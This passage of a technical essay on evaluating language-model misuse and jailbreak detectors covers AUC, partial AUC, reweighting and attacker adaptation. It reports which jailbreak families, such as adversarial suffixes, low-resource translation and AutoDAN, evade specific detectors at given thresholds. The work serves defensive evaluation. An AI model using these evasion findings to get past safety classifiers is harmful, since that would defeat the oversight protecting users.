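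Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it cut MTK's mean detection rate with Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57%. Much of MTK's apparent success had come from a threshold that real users' prompts would also have crossed.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table gives MTK's results for seven of the twelve families, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on ToxicChat.

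| Attack family | AUC, Llama-2 | Detected, Llama-2 | AUC, Mistral | Detected, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix added (SAA) | 0.942 | 11% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Translated into Zulu | 0.902 | 3% | 0.958 | 69% |
| Evolved jailbreak templates (AutoDAN) | 0.969 | 94% | 0.925 | 11% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 0.922 | 58% | 0.928 | 12% |
| JailJudge benchmark prompts | 0.895 | 55% | 0.918 | 55% |
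| Refined by an attacking model (PAIR) | 0.936 | 77% | 0.977 | 91% |
| Jailbreaks found in the wild (IJP) | 0.981 | 96% | 0.985 | 94% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935 | 57% | 0.943 | 61% |

The AUC for split requests is almost the same with Llama-2 as with Mistral, but MTK detects nearly five times as many of them with Llama-2. With Llama-3 (not in the table), the suffix attacks have an AUC of 0.918 and a detection rate of 0.2%.

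The suffix attacks on Llama-2 show how this can happen. An AUC of 0.942 means that attacks outscore 94.2% of benign prompts on average. If all the attacks score close to that level, a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts sits just above the attacks and misses them, while a slightly lower threshold catches them all. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

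On the same data, every detector did worse at a 1% false-alarm rate. None of the four detectors that use internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average with any model, although their mean AUCs reached 0.962.

MTK compares each new prompt with 1,600 stored ones, and its results also depended on which prompts were stored. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious ones with prompts resembling the suffix attacks. With Llama-3, detection of suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of suffix attacks, and it cut the average for the other families from 47% to 10%. A classifier's detection rate therefore applies only to the set of stored prompts it was measured with, and an operator that updates them needs to measure it again.

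These attacks were fixed prompts from earlier research, and nobody adapted them to the detectors. The false-alarm rates come from test sets of about 500 benign prompts, so a 1% rate means about five false alarms. The results are strong evidence that the AUC can hide failures on whole families of attack, but weaker evidence about exact detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Partial AUC and a change of data source

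The partial AUC is a compromise between the whole curve and a single point. It measures the area only up to a maximum false-alarm rate α. Alfano and colleagues, whose cyber-misuse probe appeared earlier, use α = 0.1. If TPR(*u*) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate *u*, the area is

*A* = ∫₀^α TPR(*u*) d*u*,

which they rescale to

pAUC = ½ · {1 + (*A* − α²/2) ÷ (α − α²/2)}.

A random score has *A* = α²/2 and a perfect one has *A* = α, which rescale to ½ and 1. In the example with two normal distributions, *A* is about 0.059 and the partial AUC is 0.79, compared with a full AUC of 0.92.

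The choice of measure changed which method scored higher on their benchmark of 1,750 separate requests. The probe had the highest full AUC, 0.962, compared with 0.953 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. On partial AUC, DeepSeek led by 0.893 to 0.867. The standard errors of the partial AUCs are about 0.01, so the lead is modest.

Comparing detection rates at fixed thresholds would have favoured the probe. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on other data, it caught 68% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 53%. But the probe also flagged 2.0% of the benign requests, while DeepSeek flagged only 0.13%. Detection rates are a fair way to compare classifiers only when their false-alarm rates match on the data being tested.

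Alfano and colleagues also measured what happens when training and test data come from different sources. They trained one version of the probe only on traces from their automated red-teaming campaign, and another on a similar amount of data that also included deployment and vendor traces. The table gives the partial AUC for ranking separate requests and actions.

| Training data | Tested on campaign traces | Tested on deployment and vendor traces |
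|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

A developer with only campaign data would have measured 0.937 and had no sign that the figure was much lower elsewhere. Varying the campaign wouldn't have revealed this. The researchers trained on one kind of campaign trace and tested on another, changing the model that generated the traces, the tool environment or the style of request. Five of the six changes moved the partial AUC by 0.012 or less, and the sixth lowered it by 0.029.

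The difference between sources was also larger at stricter thresholds. The gap in detection between campaign and deployment traces was about 5 percentage points at the threshold set for 5% false alarms and 19 points at the threshold set for 1% (92.1% against 72.7%). False-alarm rates also varied by source. The 5% threshold flagged 0.56% of benign sessions in a separate collection of ordinary coding work but 19% of the benign traces from one red-teaming vendor, though the vendor sample was small.

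### Comparing classifiers before choosing a threshold

Defenders of the AUC reply that developers have to compare classifiers long before anyone sets a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, how many flagged messages reviewers can read, and what happens after a flag. The probe in Anthropic's production system, for example, only selects traffic for a second classifier to check, so it can flag far more than if each flag blocked a reply. A developer who had chosen the probe for its detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have optimised it for a stricter limit than it needs.

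Detection at one false-alarm rate is also a noisy basis for comparison. A difference of about two percentage points in that rate would determine whether the suffix attacks on Llama-2 counted as almost entirely missed or entirely caught. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes the ordinary AUC as unreliable at low false-alarm rates and detection at a single rate as "too noisy". It instead plots detection against the logarithm of the false-alarm rate and takes the area between 0.1% and 10%. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%. In the two-normal example, the log-scaled area is 0.40 out of a possible 1.

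*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the ordinary AUC by default and switches to this log-scaled version when classifiers are very strong. That makes sense, because strong classifiers differ mostly at low false-alarm rates.

The defence of AUC works best when ROC curves don't cross. If every classifier produced normally distributed scores with equal variances, a higher AUC would mean better detection at every false-alarm rate. But real curves do cross. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues with Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUC of 0.962 and caught 17% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a linear probe had a mean AUC of 0.938 and caught 42%. A developer can use AUC to discard weak classifiers, but needs to compare good ones at the false-alarm rates at which they will run.

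### The same weights at one threshold

An evaluator who has already built weights for the AUC can estimate detection at any threshold with them. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* gives the formula for medical data. For a threshold *c*, the detection rate in traffic is

TPR(*c*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · 1{*s*ᵢ ≥ *c*} ÷ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where *i* runs over the labelled misuse messages and 1{*s*ᵢ ≥ *c*} equals 1 if message *i* reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The same sum over the labelled benign messages gives the false-alarm rate. No new assumption is necessary, because the three conditions that identify the AUC do so by identifying the whole distribution of scores in each class.

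In the earlier worked example, each long message had three times the weight of a short one. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches the three short misuse messages and misses the long one. It also flags one of the four benign messages, a short one. Weighting lowers the detection rate from 75% to 3/6, or 50%, and the false-alarm rate from 25% to 1/6, or 17%.

An evaluator can sweep the threshold to get a weighted ROC curve, then use it to calculate the AUC, the partial AUC and the detection rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. Reporting several of these requires no extra labels.

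The medical paper also combines the weights with predicted labels for unlabelled patients. In simulations at a 5% false-alarm rate, 200 labels from the source population were worth about 120 to 200 new labels from the target under moderate covariate shift, and about 100 to 150 under strong shift. About 45% of the simulated patients had the condition, so the results don't show how well the method would work for rare misuse or at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

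### Few messages in the tail

The formula stays valid at very low false-alarm rates, but its estimates there depend on few messages. Among 5,000 equally weighted benign messages, 50 lie above the threshold for a 1% rate and only five above the threshold for 0.1%. Unequal weights make this worse by lowering the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted messages that would give the same precision.

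Suppose the weights of 5,000 benign messages average 1, but one message has a weight of 20 because its kind is common in traffic and rare in the labelled set. That message carries 0.4% of the benign weight. If it scores 3.5 in the two-normal example, an evaluator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has to set the threshold above 3.5, since any lower threshold would put the estimated false-alarm rate at 0.4% or more. This lowers the reported detection rate from 14%, at the correct threshold of 3.09, to 7%. The same message can change the AUC by at most 0.004.

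Gao gives a formula for the minimum amount of data in the simpler case of independent, equally weighted benign cases. If the threshold is the highest of *m* benign scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds α only when all *m* scores fall below the level that a share α of benign cases exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)^*m*. Keeping that probability at or below 5% takes 59 benign cases for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These are the minimums for certifying any threshold, and a threshold certified this way may still catch no misuse.

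For the false-alarm rate, an operator can avoid the problem by using its unlabelled traffic. If *r* is the misuse rate, the share of traffic above a threshold is

flag rate = (1 − *r*) · FPR + *r* · TPR,

where FPR is the false-alarm rate. At a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 and a flag rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate must be between 0.09% and 0.1%, whatever the detection rate. A million messages put 1,000 above that threshold, compared with five in the labelled set. Public chats are a rougher substitute. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

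The operator also has to choose the unit for the false-alarm budget, such as a message or a conversation, because false alarms accumulate. If a conversation contains ten benign messages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 9.6% of such conversations will trigger at least one.

Unlabelled traffic can't provide the detection rate, which still has to be estimated from the weighted misuse messages. If one attack carries 5% of the misuse weight, moving its score from just below the threshold to just above it raises the estimated detection rate by 5 percentage points but barely changes the AUC. A family of related attacks can have a much larger effect. If the suffix attacks made up 30% of the weighted misuse on Llama-2, that family alone would add about 27 points to the detection rate when the false-alarm rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%.

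## The case that adapting attackers invalidate any fixed labelled set

Reweighting a labelled set and labelling a sample of traffic both assume that the classifier doesn't affect deployment traffic. Researchers who study adversaries object that attackers change their messages in response to it. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and send it again. If many attackers do this, the analyst is reweighting to match a population that the classifier keeps changing, and a red-team set written before launch contains no examples of the reworded messages.

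### Spam filters and spammers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Legitimate messages come from a fixed distribution, and only spam changes. Each alteration lowers the spammer's utility, and each spam message that gets through raises it by a fixed amount. The spammer's best strategy is to find the alteration that gets a message past the filter with the smallest loss of utility, and to make it if that loss is less than the gain.

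They tested the game on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, using a standard filter that adds up evidence from the words in each message. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408.

They then built a filter that anticipates the alterations. For each message *x*′ it receives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into *x*′:

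P(*x*′ | spam, after alteration) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′,

where *A*(*x*) is the spammer's altered version of *x*. This filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, with no increase in false alarms. The result depends on generous assumptions, because the filter knows the spammer's costs exactly and the spammer believes the old filter is still running.

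When the two sides kept responding to each other, the game never settled. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of a legitimate message. The spammer then dropped them, a later filter counted them as signs of legitimacy again, and the cycle repeated.

In this game the misuse rate and the benign messages stay the same. The benign half of an old labelled set would therefore still be usable, but the misuse half would contain messages in a form that spammers no longer send.

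### How far a sender will go

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave a more general model in which anyone can adapt, including people with harmless messages. The operator publishes a classifier *f* that returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person whose original message is *x* then sends

Δ(*x*) = the message *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

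where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a person changes a rejected message only if some acceptable version costs less than 2. The cost can include a loss of usefulness. For example, a spammer who removes the link to malware from a message defeats its purpose. The classifier is correct if its decision on the altered message matches the true label of the original.

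In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a threshold of 2.33 catches 37% of misuse with 1% false alarms. Suppose only attackers adapt, and lowering a message's score by one point costs 2. Attackers whose messages score between 2.33 and 3.33 will then lower them to just under 2.33, since going lower would cost more and gain nothing. Attackers whose messages score above 3.33 change nothing, because getting below the threshold would cost more than acceptance is worth. The classifier now catches only the misuse that originally scored above 3.33, or 9% of the total.

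The AUC hardly changes, because the altered messages still outscore nearly 99% of benign traffic. It would fall much more if attackers didn't know the threshold and lowered their scores until further reduction wasn't worth the effort. Suppose each point of reduction is worth 1 to them, and the effort, in the same units, is half the square of the total reduction. An attacker with original score *s* then chooses the new score *s*′ that maximises −*s*′ − ½(*s*′ − *s*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives *s*′ = *s* − 1, so every misuse score falls by one point.

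| What attackers do | Misuse detected at threshold 2.33 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 0.921 |
| Move just below the threshold when it pays | 9% | 0.920 |
| Lower every score by one point | 9% | 0.760 |

The same loss of detection can therefore come with almost no change in the AUC or with a large one, depending on what attackers know.

The operator can respond by lowering the threshold to 1.33. If benign users adapt the same way as attackers who know the threshold, the classifier blocks exactly the messages it would have blocked at 2.33 with no adaptation. If benign users don't adapt, detection still returns to 37%, but false alarms rise to 9%. Real messages have many features instead of one score, and Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable.

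### Traffic as a function of the classifier

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) drop the assumptions about costs and motives. They write the data distribution as a function D(*f*) of the deployed model *f*, and judge each model by its average loss on the data that results from deploying it. The theory covers both attackers who evade a filter and drivers who crowd onto a road because a navigation app recommended it.

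"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment produces.

A coin-tossing example from the paper, with numbers added here, shows the difference. A feature *x* is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a forecaster predicts heads with probability ½ + *bx*. The prediction influences the coin, so the true probability of heads is ½ + 0.2*x* + 0.2*bx*. A forecaster who starts with *b* = 0.2 and retrains on each new set of tosses moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25, which is the stable value because it solves *b* = 0.2 + 0.2*b*. The average squared error is ¼ − 0.4*b* + 0.6*b*², which is lowest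 at *b* = 1/3. Retraining does not reach this optimum because each round fits *b* to the latest tosses without accounting for how a larger *b* makes the coin more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- A change in the model's parameters shifts the data by at most ε times as much, where the shift is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
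- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If any condition fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

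A linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights can have a strongly convex loss, but a fine-tuned language model generally doesn't, and no one knows ε for misuse traffic. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) also shows that, in a one-dimensional model where some people adapt perfectly and the rest never do, no threshold is stable under retraining, whatever the mix of the two groups. If the operator sets a strict threshold to offset adaptation, the adapters leave the range next to it. The data in that range then come only from people who don't adapt, which makes the threshold look too strict. Retraining loosens it, the adapters exploit the looser threshold, and the next round of retraining tightens it again. Stable thresholds exist again if the adapters aim imprecisely, as real people tend to.

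Another way to get stability is to choose at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies such mixtures and uses a result that holds without restrictions on how the data respond to deployment.

Most of this is theory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that they know of no study that measured D(*f*) by deploying a series of models and recording how the data changed. Experiments usually start from a real dataset and simulate people's responses.

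### Before launch, just after it, or once behaviour settles

If traffic depends on the classifier, "the AUC on deployment traffic" can mean at least three quantities. Let AUC(*g*, D(*f*)) be the AUC of classifier *g* on the traffic that arises when *f* is deployed.

Before a new classifier *f* is deployed, traffic reflects the safeguard already running, *f*₀, so the AUC of *f* on that traffic is AUC(*f*, D(*f*₀)). Reweighting the labelled set to match logged traffic estimates this AUC if its three conditions hold.

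Just after deployment, some people have adapted to the classifier and others haven't. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models this by making the next period's data depend on both the classifier and the current data, and it allows groups to adapt at different speeds.

**Once behaviour has settled**, the AUC is AUC(*f*, D∞(*f*)), where D∞(*f*) is the distribution that traffic approaches if the operator keeps *f* unchanged. This limit may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models.

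Suppose attackers in the two-normal example eventually lower their scores by one point, covering half the remaining distance each month. The AUC is 0.921 at launch, 0.856 after one month, 0.812 after two and 0.787 after three, and it approaches 0.760. An operator deciding whether to launch needs the 0.760 figure but can estimate only the 0.921 from its logs. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that road traffic may settle within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model works. They know of no solution to slow adaptation for a method that has to wait for people's real responses.

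Adaptation can also bias comparisons between classifiers. An operator that scores the same traffic with its current classifier *f* and a candidate *g* compares AUC(*f*, D(*f*)) with AUC(*g*, D(*f*)). Attackers have had time to adapt to *f* but not to *g*. If adaptation has cut the AUC of *f* from 0.921 to 0.760, a candidate that is no better but relies on different features might still score 0.921, and its advantage could disappear after launch as attackers adapt to it.

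But a fall in the AUC isn't always bad news. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this for medical models that guide treatment. If doctors start treating only the patients at high predicted risk, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome and the model's AUC falls. The AUC can also stay high while a model does harm. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model expects to live longest. The patients refused radiotherapy have fast-growing tumours and would have benefited most from it, so they die sooner and the model's predictions look accurate.

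A misuse classifier can have a similar effect by deterring people. Suppose 80 of every 100 misuse messages are plain attacks that outscore 99% of benign traffic, and the other 20 are disguised and outscore 60% of it. The AUC is 0.91. If the senders of 60 of the plain attacks give up, the AUC falls to about 0.80, even though misuse has fallen by 60%.

### Gaming and genuine change

People who stop sending a message may have given up, or they may have disguised their request. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference causally, as one between improvement and gaming. Both change the classifier's prediction, but only improvement changes the true label. In their example, an employer favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more are improving if contributing makes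 people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute.

An attacker who hides a request's purpose from a misuse classifier is gaming it, while one who drops the harmful purpose has genuinely changed. A security professional who rewords a legitimate request after a mistaken refusal is also gaming the classifier in this sense, because the label was benign before and after, but this kind of gaming reduces false alarms.

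The distinction between gaming and genuine change determines how the new messages should be labelled. Suppose traffic has 10,000 coding questions, 10 of them misuse. The classifier starts blocking requests for attack tools, and 90 attackers send coding questions instead. If they have given up misuse and are asking ordinary questions, the misuse rate among coding questions stays at about 0.1%. If they have disguised their original requests, it rises to about 1%. The topic shares are the same in both cases, so weighting by topic gives the same weights, but in the second case the old labels would understate misuse among coding questions about tenfold. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) prove in *Causal Strategic Classification* that pure gaming can change both the mix of cases and the label rate within each kind, while genuine change can, under further conditions, leave the label rates unchanged.

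An operator can't tell how people will respond to a classifier just from the features it uses. Miller and colleagues show that a classifier can use only features that have no effect on the label and still encourage improvement, if people find it easier to change those features together with the ones that do affect the label than alone. To predict the response, the operator needs to know both what causes the label and how hard each change is to make.

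### Reporting the strongest tested attack

Supporters of this view conclude that if the traffic that matters will appear only after attackers respond, an evaluator should provoke that response before launch. The evaluator gives skilled testers access to the classifier, lets them adapt to it, and reports how well it performs against their most successful strategy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few defences designed to withstand adaptive attacks have done so, and that others soon showed most published defences to be ineffective. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues similarly for auditing a defence's weakest behaviour, because standard tests measure its average robustness. It compares this to research on privacy attacks, where early studies underestimated the risk by reporting average success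 and later ones concentrated on the most exposed records.

Worst-case reporting, unlike reweighting, doesn't require an evaluator to estimate weights for the attacks. With benign traffic held fixed, the AUC for a mix of attacks is the average of the AUCs for the separate attacks, weighted by their shares, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The same holds for the detection rate at a fixed threshold. In the earlier results for the jailbreak detector MTK on Llama-2, the lowest figures among the seven attack families in the table were an AUC of 0.895 and a detection rate of 3%. MTK would do at least that well on any mix of those seven against the same benign prompts.

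The minimum covers only the attacks tested. More skilled testers, or the same testers with another week, might find an attack that lowers it further. A developer could also get a misleadingly high minimum by hiring a weak team. The figure therefore means little unless the report states how long the testers had, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the classifier.

### If most misusers don't adapt

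Defenders of averages reply that the strongest attack may be rare. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 misuse messages, 950 from people who never adapt and 50 from people who do. A classifier that catches 80% of the first group and 5% of the second catches about 76% overall. A worst-case report would give only the 5%, which doesn't help estimate how much misuse gets through or how many reviewers to hire. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) argues that a worst-case assessment "may be uninteresting for real deployments" and recommends testing against the full range of adversaries. If two classifiers do equally badly in the worst case, for example, results against attackers with less information can break the tie.

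Jagadeesan and colleagues collected evidence from other fields that people adapt less precisely than the theory assumes. If US borrowers had adjusted their credit scores perfectly, the scores would have bunched just above 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans, but data from 2003 show no bunching there. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants earned money if an app classified them as having high incomes. Those who could see the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who couldn't see it often failed to move in the right direction. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did bunch just above the pass mark, because teachers who knew the rule and controlled the marking raised them. The bunching disappeared after the state changed the grading procedures.

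Attackers on AI systems fall between these cases. They usually can't see the classifier's score or threshold, but they learn immediately whether a message got through and, unlike loan applicants, can often try again easily.

How much adaptation distorts a reweighted AUC depends on the share *a* of misuse that comes from people who adapt. In the example where adapters lower their scores by one point, the AUC is

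(1 − *a*) × 0.921 + *a* × 0.760.

If 5% of misuse comes from adapting attackers, the true AUC is 0.913, and an estimate that ignores them is too high by only 0.008. If half does, the true AUC is 0.841 and the estimate is too high by 0.08. The theory doesn't determine this share, *a*, so it has to be estimated from evidence about deployed classifiers.

Supporters of worst-case reporting can accept this arithmetic and still object to counting every message equally. A few skilled attackers seeking help with biological weapons may account for most of the possible harm, but they barely affect an average taken mostly over crude attempts at fraud.

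## Do the labelled sets cover what appears in traffic?

Reweighting can't supply messages that the labelled set lacks. The overlap condition gives little protection against such gaps in practice, because it only requires that each kind of message in traffic has some chance, however small, of appearing in the labelled set. If a kind of message makes up 10% of traffic and each labelled message has a one-in-a-million chance of being that kind, the condition holds, but a labelled set of 5,000 will almost certainly contain none. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies a stronger condition called strict overlap. Here, it would require every message in a pool from both sources to have at least a fixed positive probability η of having come from each source.

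### Telling the two sets apart

The model that supplies the weights by predicting each message's source can also be used to test overlap. The analyst pools equal numbers of labelled and traffic messages, trains the model on part of the pool and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means the model could not tell them apart. Strict overlap requires every message's probability of coming from traffic to lie between η and 1 − η. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under this condition no model can be right more than 1 − η of the time, so an accuracy of 99% rules out any η above 1%. They also prove that the share of the pool with a probability in that range is at most (1 − accuracy) ÷ η. At 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the messages can have between a 10% and a 90% probability of coming from traffic.

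Reweighting can still work when the model separates labelled messages from traffic with high accuracy, because the AUC being estimated is for traffic alone. Labelled messages that resemble nothing in traffic get weights near zero, so they waste labelling effort but don't harm the estimate. Traffic messages that resemble nothing in the labelled set do harm it. An analyst should therefore look at the traffic messages that the model identifies as traffic with near certainty, and find out which topics, languages or lengths they have in common.

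Comparing traffic with the labelled set tests coverage much better for benign messages than for misuse. Traffic is nearly all benign, so comparing it with the labelled benign messages is a fair test of whether they cover it. Comparing it with the labelled misuse mostly shows that misuse differs from ordinary use. To test coverage of misuse, an operator would need to compare the labelled misuse with the misuse in traffic, which nobody has labelled. The operator can substitute the misuse it has already caught, but the misuse it missed is more likely to be of kinds that the labelled set lacks.

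### What the weighted messages are worth

The usual summary of a set of weights is the effective sample size,

*n*_eff = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of messages if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single message carries all the weight. For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 labelled misuse messages are of a kind that makes up 80% of misuse in traffic. If those 20 messages are weighted equally, and so are the other 980, the effective sample size is about 31.

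| Kind of misuse | Labelled messages | Share of misuse in traffic | Weight per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented kind | 20 | 80% | 0.04 |
| All other kinds | 980 | 20% | 0.0002 |

The weights sum to 1 and their squares sum to 0.032, so the effective sample size is 1 ÷ 0.032, or about 31. If the true AUC is 0.95, the standard error is up to 0.04 with 31 misuse messages, compared with up to 0.007 with 1,000 messages.

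The analyst should compute the effective sample size separately for misuse and benign messages, because a combined figure can hide a small effective sample size in one class. If this labelled set also had 4,000 benign messages with equal weights, and the weights averaged 1 in each class, the combined effective sample size would be about 690, but the AUC would still depend on the equivalent of 31 misuse messages.

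Related messages reduce the figure further. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts often come in families built from one template, and divides the sample size by the standard correction 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With ten messages per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, which would reduce the 31 to about 16.

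In published evaluations of language models, effective sample sizes range from nearly the full sample to a tiny fraction of it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) weights test questions to compare models more fairly. Across 120 comparisons, the median effective sample size was 90% of the actual sample size, and the lowest was 14%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates how well a model would do if a system drew *N* answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. On a set of mathematics problems, the effective sample size was 3,973 for a system that drew a single answer, but only about 25 for one that drew 256 answers and about 10 for one that drew 512.

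### How fast the required sample grows

The number of labelled messages needed grows exponentially with the mismatch between the two sets. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density-ratio weight over the target population:

*D* = Σᵥ *p*(*v* | traffic) · log *w*(*v*).

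They prove that a sample of roughly exp(*D*) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. The result also covers estimates that divide by the total weight, as the weighted AUC does. If *D* is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, an accurate estimate needs about 150 messages at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10, and 3.3 million at 15.

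The sample size needed for a rare part of the target depends on the divergence between that part and the sampled data, so a labelled set can match ordinary traffic closely and still be far too small for misuse. In the example above, the under-represented kind's share of misuse is 40 times as large in traffic as in the labelled set. The divergence for misuse is therefore 0.8 × log 40 + 0.2 × log 0.204, or 2.6 nats, and the rule requires about 14 misuse messages. That is a minimum for a roughly right answer, and the effective sample size of 31 is a better guide to its precision.

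The rule is approximate. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of reweighting 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so the rule gives an estimate of about 3,700 repetitions of the 100 tosses. But the logarithms of the weights have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the number needed could easily be 50 times larger.

### Gaps that the weights don't show

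The effective sample size is calculated only from messages in the labelled set, so it can rise when a type of misuse is missing from the set entirely. Suppose the 20 under-represented messages were missing and the other 980 were in the right proportions relative to one another. All the weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 980, although the set would represent only 20% of the misuse in traffic.

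The standard error computed from the sample has a similar weakness. In the coin example it stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, which gave a false impression of accuracy. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that samples tend to pass this kind of check by a size that does not depend on how different the two distributions are. They suggest instead accepting the sample if the largest weight's share of the total is, on average, below a limit such as 1%. That share is 4% in the example with 1,000 misuse messages, so the set would fail. But they also construct a case in which this check gives the wrong answer, because half of the target distribution is a single outcome that the sample almost never includes.

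Landesberg and Narayan (2025) encountered this problem with language models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They used answers logged from one system to estimate how highly a strong AI judge would rate several systems' answers to 4,961 prompts. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were of a kind the other systems typically gave.

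They explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. If a region contains a share α of the target and a share β of the *n* logged cases, the standard error is at least

σ · α ÷ √(β*n*),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome within the region. In the misuse example α is 0.8, β is 0.02 and *n* is 1,000, which gives 0.18σ. This is the standard error from 31 equally weighted messages. Smoothing the weights can raise the effective sample size above 31, but it doesn't add any messages of the under-represented kind.

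A doubly robust estimator doesn't remove the difficulty. Landesberg and Narayan's version ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, slightly below the 94.4% they got from predicted ratings of fresh answers alone. They attribute the difference to noise from the estimator's weighted part.

A better check is to compute the weight, or density ratio, of each traffic message and count how many have a ratio that is large relative to the number of labelled messages. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) suggests this check. It refines Chatterjee and Diaconis's result for rare events, proving that a weighted estimate of a rare event's probability converges if and only if the density ratio of a random case from the rare part of the target becomes negligible compared with the sample size. In the earlier example of a labelled set with no Portuguese,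 the Portuguese messages in traffic would have very large ratios even if every labelled message had an ordinary weight. For misuse, the check again needs some confirmed misuse from traffic.

### Trimming extreme weights

When a few weights are very large, analysts often trim them, for example by capping them. In the example, the density ratio is 40 for the under-represented kind and about 0.2 for the rest. Suppose the classifier's AUC is 0.70 against the under-represented kind and 0.98 against the others, with the benign messages fixed.

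| Weights | Share of misuse weight on the under-represented kind | Effective sample size | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 80% | 31 | 0.76 |
| Capped at 10 | 50% | 78 | 0.84 |
| All equal | 2% | 1,000 | 0.97 |

The cap more than doubles the effective sample size, but the resulting AUC of 0.84 is for hypothetical traffic in which this kind of attack makes up half of misuse instead of 80%. A confidence interval computed from the capped weights will be narrower, but it will be centred on an estimate of that hypothetical AUC instead of the AUC on deployment traffic.

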